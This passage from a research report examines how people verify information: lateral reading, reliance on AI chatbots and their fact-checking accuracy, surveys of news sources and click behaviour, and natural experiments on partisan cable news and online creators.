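The patient still leaves the chemistry to others, and she leaves much of the judgement about the site to Wikipedia's editors and to reporters. Lateral reading is therefore a skilled form of offloading, because the reader chooses whom to ask and looks for people with no stake in the site. It is a practical way to collect two of Goldman's kinds of evidence, from third parties and about the site's interests. It also shares the weaknesses of that evidence. A reader who believes that Wikipedia and the newspapers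 are corrupt can follow every step and end up trusting the site more, and others may not have written anything about a small new site.

Teachers can pass on the habit in a few lessons. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* compared 136 students whose civics course included lessons in lateral reading with 94 whose course did not. After the lessons, the first group were more likely to read laterally on test problems and to judge the sources correctly. On a five-point scale, their average rating of how often they looked up who publishes a website rose from 3.01 to 3.53, while the other group's rose from 2.76 to 2.97. How often they said they compared information with another source hardly changed, perhaps because they thought they already did so often. In a later trial by Wineburg and colleagues, with 499 high-school students across an American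 school district, those who had six 50-minute lessons improved more at judging online sources than those in ordinary classes.

Both trials tested students before and after the lessons, so the results don't show whether they still read laterally a year later. Students taking a test also know they should be suspicious. Lessons in how to check may not help readers who never think to check outside a test.

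### An assistant that is right half the time

A chatbot makes checking much easier than lateral reading does, because it gives a verdict directly. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied what people do with such a verdict when it may be wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In most conditions, they could consult an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short, confident explanation.

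The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory. Those with the assistant opened it on just over half of the puzzles. They adopted its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. In the third experiment, with 450 people online, some could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved, including those on which they never opened the assistant.

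| | No assistant | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which people still use their own judgement to direct the tool. In this report's terms, surrender is offloading without even checking the source.

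The 80% overstates how many people the assistant misled, because its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and over half of the answers were wrong even without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People opened the assistant on 53% of these puzzles. If it had no effect when they didn't open it, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did. By the same reasoning, right advice raised accuracy by about 46 points.

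Payment and feedback made people more likely to reject wrong advice. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% among the others. But much of the improvement in the table came from people thinking harder on their own, since accuracy without the assistant also rose by about 22 points. When the assistant was wrong, the paid group's accuracy was still 19 points lower than when they worked unaided. Averaged over right and wrong advice, they solved 63.3% of the puzzles with the assistant and 64.2% without it, so an assistant that was right half the time did not improve their accuracy.

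The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Feedback seems the more likely cause of the new scepticism, because people could learn of the assistant's mistakes only from the feedback, and the cash bonus alone made no significant difference in the earlier fact-checking experiment. Outside the laboratory, people rarely find out promptly that a chatbot misled them.

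The assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident in individual answers whether the advice had been right or wrong, so their confidence did not help them notice bad advice. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the bad advice, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

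The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants a 30-second limit. Without the assistant, their accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Those who consulted the assistant regularly still solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12% when it was wrong.

### Whether following the assistant is a mistake

Shaw and Nave note that surrender is not inherently irrational, and their results support this. In the first experiment, a participant who solved 46% of the puzzles alone would have done slightly better by copying every answer from an assistant that was right half the time. Participants also had no reason to think anybody had tampered with the assistant. If they expected it to be right nine times in ten, as many users of such tools probably would, copying was the best policy short of checking each answer. This reasoning applies Zagzebski's argument for adopting an authority's answer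 outright to a machine.

The behaviour looks careless because these answers were easy to check. Suppose the assistant says that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, which is too much. This check takes seconds, and under the cost model it is worthwhile even when the adviser is fairly reliable. The experiments are therefore good evidence about whether people use the knowledge they have when a machine can do the work for them, but weaker evidence about people who lack that knowledge, such as the patient with a question about drug chemistry.

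The results also differ from those on advice from other people, which participants tend to underuse. But in those experiments people first make their own estimate, which they can then average with the advice. Someone who opens a chatbot often hasn't formed an answer yet, and two different answers to a puzzle can't be averaged. An experiment that made people answer before consulting the assistant would show how much of the surrender comes from asking first.

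### How accurate chatbots are as fact-checkers

If people mostly adopt what a chatbot tells them, its accuracy matters more than their vigilance. In an early study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave people fact-checks that an early version of ChatGPT had written for political headlines. The model identified most of the false headlines but was often unsure about true ones. On average, its fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

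That model is several generations old. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 questions about fresh news from six regions to six assistants every day for two weeks. The assistants answered 88% correctly on average, and the best reached about 95%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 16 percentage points higher than the older GPT-4o mini. The paper warns that people rely more on a tool that fails one time in twenty than on one that fails one time in three, so the better tool's rare mistakes may do more harm. The test conditions were also favourable, because the questions had definite answers.

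Political claims are harder to judge. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had chosen. The models did poorly, even those that could reason at length or search the web, but they did better when the researchers gave them selected evidence. Some of the errors may not mislead people much, such as answering "False" when PolitiFact chose "Mostly False".

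Human fact-checkers often disagree with each other, which limits what such scores can mean. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied users of X who ask a chatbot about a post by tagging it in a reply, usually Grok, which X runs itself, but sometimes Perplexity. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. A later version of the study, cited by Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*, used 188 posts and found 57.9% agreement for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. By that measure, Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did, though about two in five verdicts still differed.

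Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a tenth of those that used phrases such as "is this true". Of the doubted posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. To test these verdicts, the researchers put several hundred of the same claims to a Perplexity model with web search. When that model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This is weaker support than agreement between independent people, because two chatbots can make the same mistake if they have used the same sources.

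The results on search look worse at these proportions. If half of the stories people look up are false, searching helps slightly according to the two experiments with separate groups and does harm according to the other three. Someone who believes the answers of a chatbot that is right four times in five does considerably better than chance.

Grok was also fast, typically answering 59 seconds after a request. But users could seldom check an answer from its text, because only 30% of answers named a source or gave a link, and 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. When an answer named no source, users who wanted to read laterally had none to look up.

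Grok has done worse when little reliable information exists. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented inaccurate and conflicting answers as faked footage spread. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covered another conflict in the region, found that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated images and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers such as the Persian-language site Factnameh. Chatbots are probably subject to data voids too, since they can only search what others have published, and the correct answers ASL19 found show how much they can depend on human fact-checkers.

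### Who believes a chatbot's verdict

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' reactions depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were also much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. People therefore seem to treat a chatbot's name as a source cue, much as they treat a newspaper's name.

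The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which AI fact-checks persuaded mainly progressives. The samples were small, and attitudes to particular chatbots may change quickly with their companies' reputations. Few bystanders may see chatbots' verdicts anyway. Wack and Warren report that Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X and found that its answers often reached only small audiences.

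### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

The most hopeful evidence comes from longer conversations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Some then spent three rounds discussing it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against the theory and could see what each person had written. The others talked with it about something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

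This result fits Levy's view better than Cassam's in their dispute over Oliver, who believes that the government destroyed the World Trade Center. If people like Oliver were simply too prejudiced to weigh evidence, facts that addressed their own reasons should have had little effect. The result also suggests that fewer conspiracy theorists live in sealed echo chambers than one might fear. But belief fell by only 20%, and people whose echo chamber has taught them to distrust AI companies may never agree to such a conversation.

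Participants in Costello and his colleagues' study and in Shaw and Nave's may have been doing much the same thing, moving towards what a fluent and apparently well-informed adviser told them. Costello's participants talked to a chatbot that was almost always right, and they became better informed. Shaw and Nave's participants used one that had been rigged to be wrong on some puzzles, and on those puzzles they did worse than people with no help. Researchers could next instruct a chatbot to argue for a false theory just as patiently, and compare how far people move in each direction.

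## Surveys and records of how people check and share

In experiments, researchers give people a headline and a search engine or chatbot to check it with, but at home people decide for themselves whether a claim needs checking and whom to ask. Researchers can study these decisions through surveys or through records of what people click on and share, and the two methods produce rather different results.

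### Where people say they would check

For the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 97,000 people online in 48 markets (countries and territories), roughly 2,000 in each. It asked where they would usually go if they came across something important in the news online that they suspected was false and decided to check it. They could choose several answers. The table gives percentages.

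| | All | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35 and over | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 38 | 36 | 39 | 29 | 46 |
| An official source, such as a government website | 35 | 37 | 34 | 25 | 43 |
| A search engine | 33 | 33 | 33 | 28 | 37 |
| A fact-checking website | 25 | 24 | 25 | 19 | 30 |
| Somebody they know and trust | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| Comments from other users | 18 | 22 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
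| Wikipedia | 17 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 19 |
| Social media or a video network | 14 | 21 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| An AI chatbot | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Another 13% did not know where they would go.

Younger people named trusted news sources as places to check information almost as often as older people did. Yet *Understanding Young News Audiences at a Time of Rapid Change* (Robertson, Ross Arguedas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across nine countries, 14% of people aged 18 to 24 mainly reached online news by going straight to a publisher's site or app, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over. Many young people therefore seem to think of a news outlet as somewhere to go when in doubt, even if they get their daily news elsewhere. They differ from older people mainly in also naming social media, other users' comments and chatbots.

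Education made a bigger difference. People with little formal education were 17 percentage points less likely than the highly educated to name a trusted news source and 18 points less likely to name an official one. They were also more likely not to know where to go. Anderson thought a high-school education and access to the Web were usually enough to judge who the experts are. The survey suggests that people with the least schooling are less likely to look where she did, though it did not test their judgement.

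People on the left and right were about equally likely to choose trusted news sources (44% and 42%), but people on the right were less likely to choose official sources (35% against 40%), fact-checkers (25% against 31%) and Wikipedia (17% against 21%). The fifth of respondents who could not say where they stood politically differed more from both groups. Only 24% of them would go to a trusted news source, and 29% did not know where they would go, compared with 6% on the left and 9% on the right.

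People who give the same answer may also have different news sources in mind. When YouGov asked which ones, Danes most often named the public broadcaster DR, Britons the BBC, and Americans CNN and Fox News. In an episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who wrote the chapter on checking, pointed out that CNN and Fox News are each trusted by one side of American politics and viewed very sceptically by the other. Two Americans who both say they would check with a news source they trust may therefore reach opposite conclusions.

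The 38% excludes people who did not choose a news source but said they would use a search engine or social media and look for news outlets there. Counting them raises the share who would rely on publishers to 43%. The chapter adds that the other 62% "do not think of publishers as the first place to turn", but YouGov did not ask people where they would turn first.

More importantly, the question is about someone who already doubts a story and has decided to check it, so the answers don't show how often people doubt or check stories. They may also reflect what people admire more than what they do. A quarter of respondents named fact-checking websites, but Nielsen described the regular audience of such sites as minuscule compared with that of news sites.

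### News from platforms and creators

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets. In the previous week, 54% of them had got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. Social media and video networks led for the first time because the other two had lost audience since 2020. Television fell 13 points and news sites 12, while social media and video networks stayed much the same.

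Someone who watches a BBC clip on YouTube gets news from a platform but still relies on the BBC, so this lead does not show that people have switched to different authorities. The share of people who get news only from social media and video networks is a better sign of change. It doubled from 6% in 2020 to 12% in 2026.

In the survey, 37% agreed that they could trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the institute began asking in 2015. For news on social media, the figure was 22%. The institute thinks overall trust is falling partly because people get more of their news from places they trust less, since trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better. It also argues that people put convenience ahead of trust when they choose news sources. If so, many people use sources they do not fully trust, and the survey cannot show whether they check what they read there.

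News creators reached 27% of respondents each week, or 46% counting entertainers and other personalities who sometimes discuss current affairs. Respondents as a whole rated creators as more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional outlets, but less trustworthy and less impartial. People who got news from creators preferred them on every quality in the survey, including trustworthiness. They may have learned from experience that their favourite creators are reliable, or chosen creators who already agreed with them.

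Most of these people still used traditional media, and they used more of it than the average respondent. Of the 27%, about half (47%, or 13% of all respondents) said that creators met most or all of their need for news. Only 3% of respondents said that creators met all of it.

People who get news only from creators may matter more than their small number suggests. In the United States, they were more likely than others to place themselves on the far left or far right, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026). They and the people who relied mostly on creators made up 12% of Americans in the survey. This combined group was three times as likely as the general public to call creators' news more trustworthy than the mainstream media's.

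This preference is not always a sign of gullibility. In Turkey, where Reporters Without Borders estimates that the government controls about 90% of the national media, the five most frequently named creators all criticize the government, and many creators are journalists who can no longer work freely in the mainstream media. A Turkish viewer who trusts them over television may be choosing the better source. To judge people's trust in creators, researchers would need to know how accurate the creators are, which respondents' ratings don't measure.

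In the survey, 45% of respondents also said they preferred news that does not take sides. In the institute's comparison with six years earlier, this share fell only from 51% to 48%, and the share who preferred news that matched their own views fell from 24% to 20%. The 2026 figures of 45% and 48% differ probably because the comparison covers fewer markets. But each respondent decides what counts as taking sides, and a regular viewer of a partisan channel may sincerely think that it is neutral.

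The American polling organisation Pew Research Center asks a similar question about "news influencers", whom it defines as people with a large social media following who often post about news or political or social issues. In August 2025, 21% of American adults said they regularly got news from them, the same share as in 2024, according to its *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025). The share was 38% among adults under 30 and 8% among those aged 65 and over. Republicans (21%) and Democrats (22%) hardly differed.

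When asked how they mostly got this news, 69% of these people said they happened to come across it, and 31% said they were looking for it. This makes the platform's choice of what to show more important, because for many people that choice comes before any choice of whom to follow.

Pew listed seven possible reasons for getting news from influencers and asked people how much each one mattered. The most common major reasons were help in understanding events (54%) and speed with breaking news (54%), followed by a feeling of authenticity (49%). Among people aged 50 and over, 52% gave matching opinions or values as a major reason, compared with 35% of younger people. Accuracy was not on the list, so the survey did not measure how much it matters to the audience. The importance of authenticity fits Porter's worry about manipulators, since a speaker can seem sincere without knowing anything about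 the subject.

### Asking a chatbot about the news

The share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. The institute found no increase in the United States, but Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reported for Pew in December that the American share had risen slightly since 2025. The findings may differ because the institute did its fieldwork earlier, around January. In October, Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for that purpose.

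Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. The average for everyone is 20% because non-users are far more numerous. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether people start using chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use. Fewer than half of users trust this news, so many people ask a chatbot about the news without being sure that they can rely on it.

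About a third of users (33%) said they had asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was. Doing so hands over the source check itself, which laypeople could usually still do themselves. The request was relatively common in markets with low press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, or low trust in news, such as Hungary and Romania. People there may have good reason to want a second opinion about their newspapers. The quality of the chatbot's opinion depends on what others have written about the outlet, as it does for a person who reads laterally.

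In Haner's report, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But they could report only the errors they had noticed, and the experiments with a rigged assistant suggest that people miss many. The 57% could therefore reflect frequent chatbot mistakes, alert users, or both.

In the institute's 2026 survey, 42% of people who used chatbots for news across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot's answer to the original news source. They made up about 4% of all respondents, because only about 9% used chatbots for news. The 4% figure therefore does not mean that 96% of chatbot users take the answer on trust.

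| Say they always or often click through to the news source | Share of all respondents | Share of people who use it for news |
|---|---|---|
| From a chatbot | 4% | 42% |
| From a search engine | 19% | 44% |
| From social media | 17% | 36% |

Chatbot users therefore said they clicked through about as often as search engine users did. The comparison is rough because people who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely and might click through wherever they saw a story. Chatbot users who clicked were more likely than the other two groups to say they wanted to verify the story or find out more about the source. All these figures are self-reported.

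### Sharing a link without opening it

In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the time, people shared a link without clicking on it first.

Facebook logs clicks and shares, so Meta, its owner, can count how many users shared a link without having clicked on it on Facebook. Meta gave the researchers totals for each link, not individual users' histories. The researchers inferred from these totals, without observing anyone reading, that most people who shared these links had not read the articles.

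The inference is reasonable but may be too strong. Someone who reads an article in a newspaper's app and later shares it on Facebook may leave no click on Facebook. The count is of shares, not people, so a minority who share dozens of links a day could account for much of the 75%. The links had all been widely shared, and the pattern could differ for obscure articles or private messages. Clicks may also overstate how much people read and check, since a click does not show that anybody finished the article or checked the claim.

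Sundar and colleagues found that politically extreme links, and links that matched the user's own politics, attracted more shares without clicks. Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts this, because its users pass on articles they agree with and inspect the others. Sundar and colleagues' study also included 2,969 links to false stories. Conservatives accounted for about 77% of the shares without clicks of these links and liberals for 14%, but 76% to 82% of the links came from conservative sites. The difference may therefore reflect which false stories were in circulation more than how carefully either side reads.

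The records cannot show why people shared what they had not opened, because a share looks the same in the log whatever the reason. One user may trust the newspaper and leave the checking to its editors. Another may have learned that this kind of headline gets likes, and a third may not have thought about accuracy at all. The experiments on trust, habit and inattention try to separate these explanations.

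### What people do after a search

Search is a better place to look for evidence of checking, because people who search are at least trying to find something out. In *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, Reed (2026) reported for Pew that seven in ten American adults at least sometimes use search engines for news, often to verify a story or find out more about it. But people may now stop at the AI-written summary at the top of the results page.

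Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on the web browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to let researchers track it during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches. The researchers reran every search in April and got an AI summary for 18% of them. They inferred what each person did after a search from the address and time of the next page that person visited.

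| After a Google search | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% is striking because 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, which made checking easy. Nearly everyone who saw a summary either accepted it, looked elsewhere or did not care enough to continue.

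The summaries may not have caused the whole difference between 8% and 15%. Summaries appeared after 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", and after 53% of searches of ten words or more, but after only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who ask a simple question may need only a one-line answer, with or without AI. To measure the summaries' own effect, Pew would have had to show them to some people and hide them from others who made the same search.

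The method has smaller gaps as well. A summary that appeared in April might not have appeared in March, or might have had different wording. The researchers collected only the first three sources in each summary, so they would have missed a click on a fourth. They also tracked only devices that had the tracking app installed, so someone who read a summary on a laptop and then phoned a pharmacist would appear to have stopped at the summary.

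### What people say and what they do

People seem to click through to sources less often than they say they do. In the institute's survey, 44% of those who use search engines for news said they always or often click through to the source. In Pew's records, people clicked on a result after only 15% of searches, even when there was no AI summary. Some respondents probably exaggerated because opening the source sounds responsible.

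But both figures could be accurate. Suppose a woman makes 80 searches a month, five of them about the news. She opens a result for three of those five, and for five of the other 75, which are mostly about opening hours and spelling. She can truthfully say that she often opens a result when she searches for news, although she does so for only 10% of all her searches. Pew counted searches of every kind, while the institute asked about news. The two studies also covered different people, since Pew studied only Americans.

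The same caution applies to the 42% of chatbot users who say they click through and the 1% of visits in which people clicked on a source in Google's summary. People who ask a chatbot about the news have chosen to use it, whereas Google's summary appears whether or not the searcher wants it.

Publishers' records suggest that people now click on search results less often. Chartbeat, an analytics company cited by the Reuters Institute, found that Google searches sent a third less traffic to more than 2,500 sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. In the institute's own survey, the share of people who mainly reach online news through search stayed the same among older people and fell by only three percentage points among those under 35. People apparently still search for news but visit fewer of the sites they find. The traffic figures cannot show whether AI summaries caused the drop, or whether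 people who no longer click are worse informed.

Even honest survey answers leave out what people do not notice, such as the influence of other people's presence in Jun and her colleagues' experiments or the claims they never thought of checking. Records cover those moments, but only as an absence of activity. The log looks the same whether a person who scrolls past a false story believes it or recognises it as false.

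Members of Pew's panel answer surveys and let researchers track their browsing, so a study of them could connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could identify each member's searches about the news and ask within a day why the person had or had not opened a source and what they now believed. They could then tell how many of the people who stopped at the summary had decided to trust it and how many had never considered whether it was true.

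## Field evidence on partisan channels and online creators

Surveys cannot show whether news creators earned their followers' trust or attracted people who already agreed with them. Almost any comparison between audiences has the same problem, because people choose most of what they watch.

If regular viewers of a conservative channel worry about immigration more than other people do, the channel may have worried them, or they may have picked it because they were already worried. Another factor, such as their age or where they live, may also explain both their worry and their choice of channel. Following the same people for several years doesn't rule out these other explanations, because voters whose views are moving to the right may change channels for that reason. Researchers call this problem self-selection. To avoid it, they need to study people who watch a source for reasons unrelated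 to their opinions.

### When chance decides the channel

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, started in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies in about 20% of American towns carried it. In *The Fox News effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) treated the channel's spread as a natural experiment. They studied 9,256 towns and concluded that, after allowing for other differences between towns, it was largely accidental which ones had Fox. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox. The channel also affected turnout and the Republican share of the Senate vote.

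Many people in those towns never watched Fox, so the effect on viewers must have been larger than the effect on towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how they measured the audience. For example, a gain of half a point means that one in ten viewers switched if viewers were 5% of voters, but one in four if they were only 2%.

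DellaVigna and Kaplan could not tell whether the effect would last. Rational voters might believe a new channel at first and discount its reports once they learned which way it leaned, but other voters might never adjust.

In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used accidental differences in the channel numbers that cable companies gave Fox News in different places. People watch a channel more if it comes earlier in the order, as the American Economic Association (AEA) explains in *Cable news impact on the political divide* (2017). Among viewers whose local channel number led them to watch Fox News for 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.3 percentage points.

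Martin and Yurukoglu tested whether cable companies had given Fox low channel numbers where customers were already conservative. They found that channel numbers did not follow the local characteristics that predict viewing and voting. They also looked at satellite customers, whose channel numbers do not depend on the local cable company. These customers did not watch Fox more in places where its cable number was low, as we would expect them to if those places already liked it.

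The average increase of 2.5 minutes may hide large differences between viewers, some of whom may have watched enough to change their vote. If one viewer in 60 watched an extra two and a half hours and the rest watched the same amount as before, the average increase would be 2.5 minutes. A gain of 0.3 points would then mean that about 18% of those who watched more had changed their vote, which is within DellaVigna and Kaplan's range.

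Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model in which voters choose news that suits them and their views shift as they watch. Yurukoglu told the AEA that, in this model, removing one partisan channel would swing vote shares by up to 6 or 7 percent in later years. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a few minutes of viewing. If it is roughly right, viewers did not learn to discount Fox after a few years, although a growing audience could also have made the effect larger.

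### Two presenters on one network

In early 2020 the two most popular cable news shows in the United States were both on Fox. Tucker Carlson warned his viewers about Covid-19 from early February, while Sean Hannity dismissed the danger at first and began to change his position in late February. In *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020) used this difference to study the effects of relying on a presenter for facts about a disease. They found that areas with more exposure to Hannity's show had more cases and deaths. Their survey also found that Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour later than other Fox viewers.

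Both audiences had chosen Fox, so they probably differed less from each other than Fox and CNN viewers do. But people still chose between the two presenters, and Hannity's viewers might have been older. The researchers therefore compared areas, first adjusting for measured differences between them and then using local habits about when people watch television. Hannity came on after Carlson, so people in areas where viewers tend to watch later in the evening saw relatively more of Hannity, whatever they thought of him. Both methods gave the same answer.

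Viewers who took no precautions could infect people who had never seen the show, so its effect on cases was not limited to its audience. Bursztyn and colleagues used an epidemic model to account for this spread. Because infections multiply, a presenter who misleads a fairly small number of people for a few weeks can do a lot of harm.

Few viewers could have checked either presenter's claims about a new virus. Like Hardwig's layperson, they relied on someone else, but that person was not an expert either. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the paper, reports an experiment in which people on both the left and the right chose opinion programmes over straight news, even when the researchers offered them large rewards for learning objective facts. Large rewards should have drawn away people who watched only for entertainment, so many viewers probably regard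 opinion presenters as good sources of fact.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Votes and infections do not show what viewers were thinking. The political scientist David Broockman wrote on Twitter that there was plenty of evidence that partisan media affect votes but little about why, according to Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid to Watch*.

A channel may tell viewers things they did not know or leave out things that would have changed their minds. It may also change whom they trust, so that they later believe reports they would once have doubted.

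Omission is the hardest of these for a viewer to notice, because checking the claims they hear doesn't reveal the ones left out. A station that supports the mayor could truthfully report every school he opens and never mention that he is on trial for taking a bribe. A viewer who checked each report would find no mistakes. To learn about the trial, they would have to look at a second source, and they would have no particular reason to do so.

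Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, call this kind of omission "partisan coverage filtering". They tested it in an experiment with 763 Fox viewers (Fortune, 2022). According to Columbia Journalism Review, the participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week and hardly any CNN, and 92% of them were Republicans. The researchers chose more than 300 of them at random and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN in September 2020, with regular quizzes on what they had seen. These viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week for four weeks.

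PolitiFact reports that the viewers knew more about Donald Trump's positions and believed less misinformation about Joe Biden than the control group did. Their attitudes changed less. According to figures from the paper cited in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the viewers' opinion of Trump fell by about 0.07 of a standard deviation and their opinion of Biden rose by about 0.05, though the rise could be due to chance.

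The evidence is less clear on whether the viewers came to trust Fox less. PolitiFact reports that they became more aware that a channel chooses which topics to cover. That is a reason to rely less on any single channel, but someone can know that a newspaper is selective and still trust what it prints. Chmel and colleagues report that the effects faded quickly and that most of the viewers soon returned to their old viewing habits when the payments stopped, which suggests that they had not lost much trust.

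Truth or Fiction notes that the researchers never told participants to stop watching Fox, so a loyal viewer could record a Fox show and watch it later. The trial therefore measured what happens when Fox viewers add a lot of CNN. A complete switch might have had a larger effect.

The viewers learned facts from CNN, so many of them were probably in an epistemic bubble rather than an echo chamber, although they chose to return to the bubble. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences do not want to watch alternatives.

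Some of this reluctance may come from not knowing the alternatives. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, matched survey answers with records of web browsing and found that people were hostile to the other party's news outlets even though they rarely saw them. They argue that this hostility rests on inaccurate stereotypes, and that seeing these outlets can improve people's opinion of them. If they are right, seeing more of the other side's news would lead some partisans to trust it a little more, but they would first need a reason to look at it.

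### Following creators for five months

The largest trial with online creators took place during the 2024 US election campaign. Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. They asked most of them to follow five creators they did not already follow, from August to December. An algorithm picked creators to suit each participant from one of three groups:

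- Rarely political creators usually made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities. They also made about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos on policy for the Better Internet Initiative, a programme that pays creators to cover public issues.
- Mostly political creators commented on the news from a progressive and often partisan point of view.
- Non-political creators left politics out almost entirely.

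Other participants received short texts and emails about the same policy issues, and a control group received nothing.

Recommending creators did little by itself to make people watch them. Participants watched much more when they could earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the creators' non-political content, and the main results are for this group. They reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group. The table shows how the two groups differed in the last week of the campaign and in January 2025.

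| Difference from the control group | Rarely political creators | Mostly political creators | Non-political creators | Texts and emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions answered correctly, October (control group: 43%) | +9.8 points | +18.8 points | +4.6 points | +4.1 points |
| News questions answered correctly, January (control group: 57%) | +7.4 points | +14.2 points | +5.5 points | +2.3 points |
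| Chose to give to a liberal cause, January (control group: 61%) | +12.7 points | +8.5 points | +5.6 points | +4.6 points |
| Political position in standard deviations, October (plus means more liberal) | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Political position in standard deviations, January | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The firmest results are the gains in knowledge and the gifts to liberal causes, which both held up when Chmel and colleagues corrected for the many comparisons they had made. To measure giving, the researchers had participants divide $100 among charities and paid out 50 of the choices, picked at random. The changes in political position were smaller and less certain. People who followed mostly political creators were about 6 points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris than people who followed non-political ones, but there was no similar change in their votes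 for the House or the Senate, and turnout did not rise.

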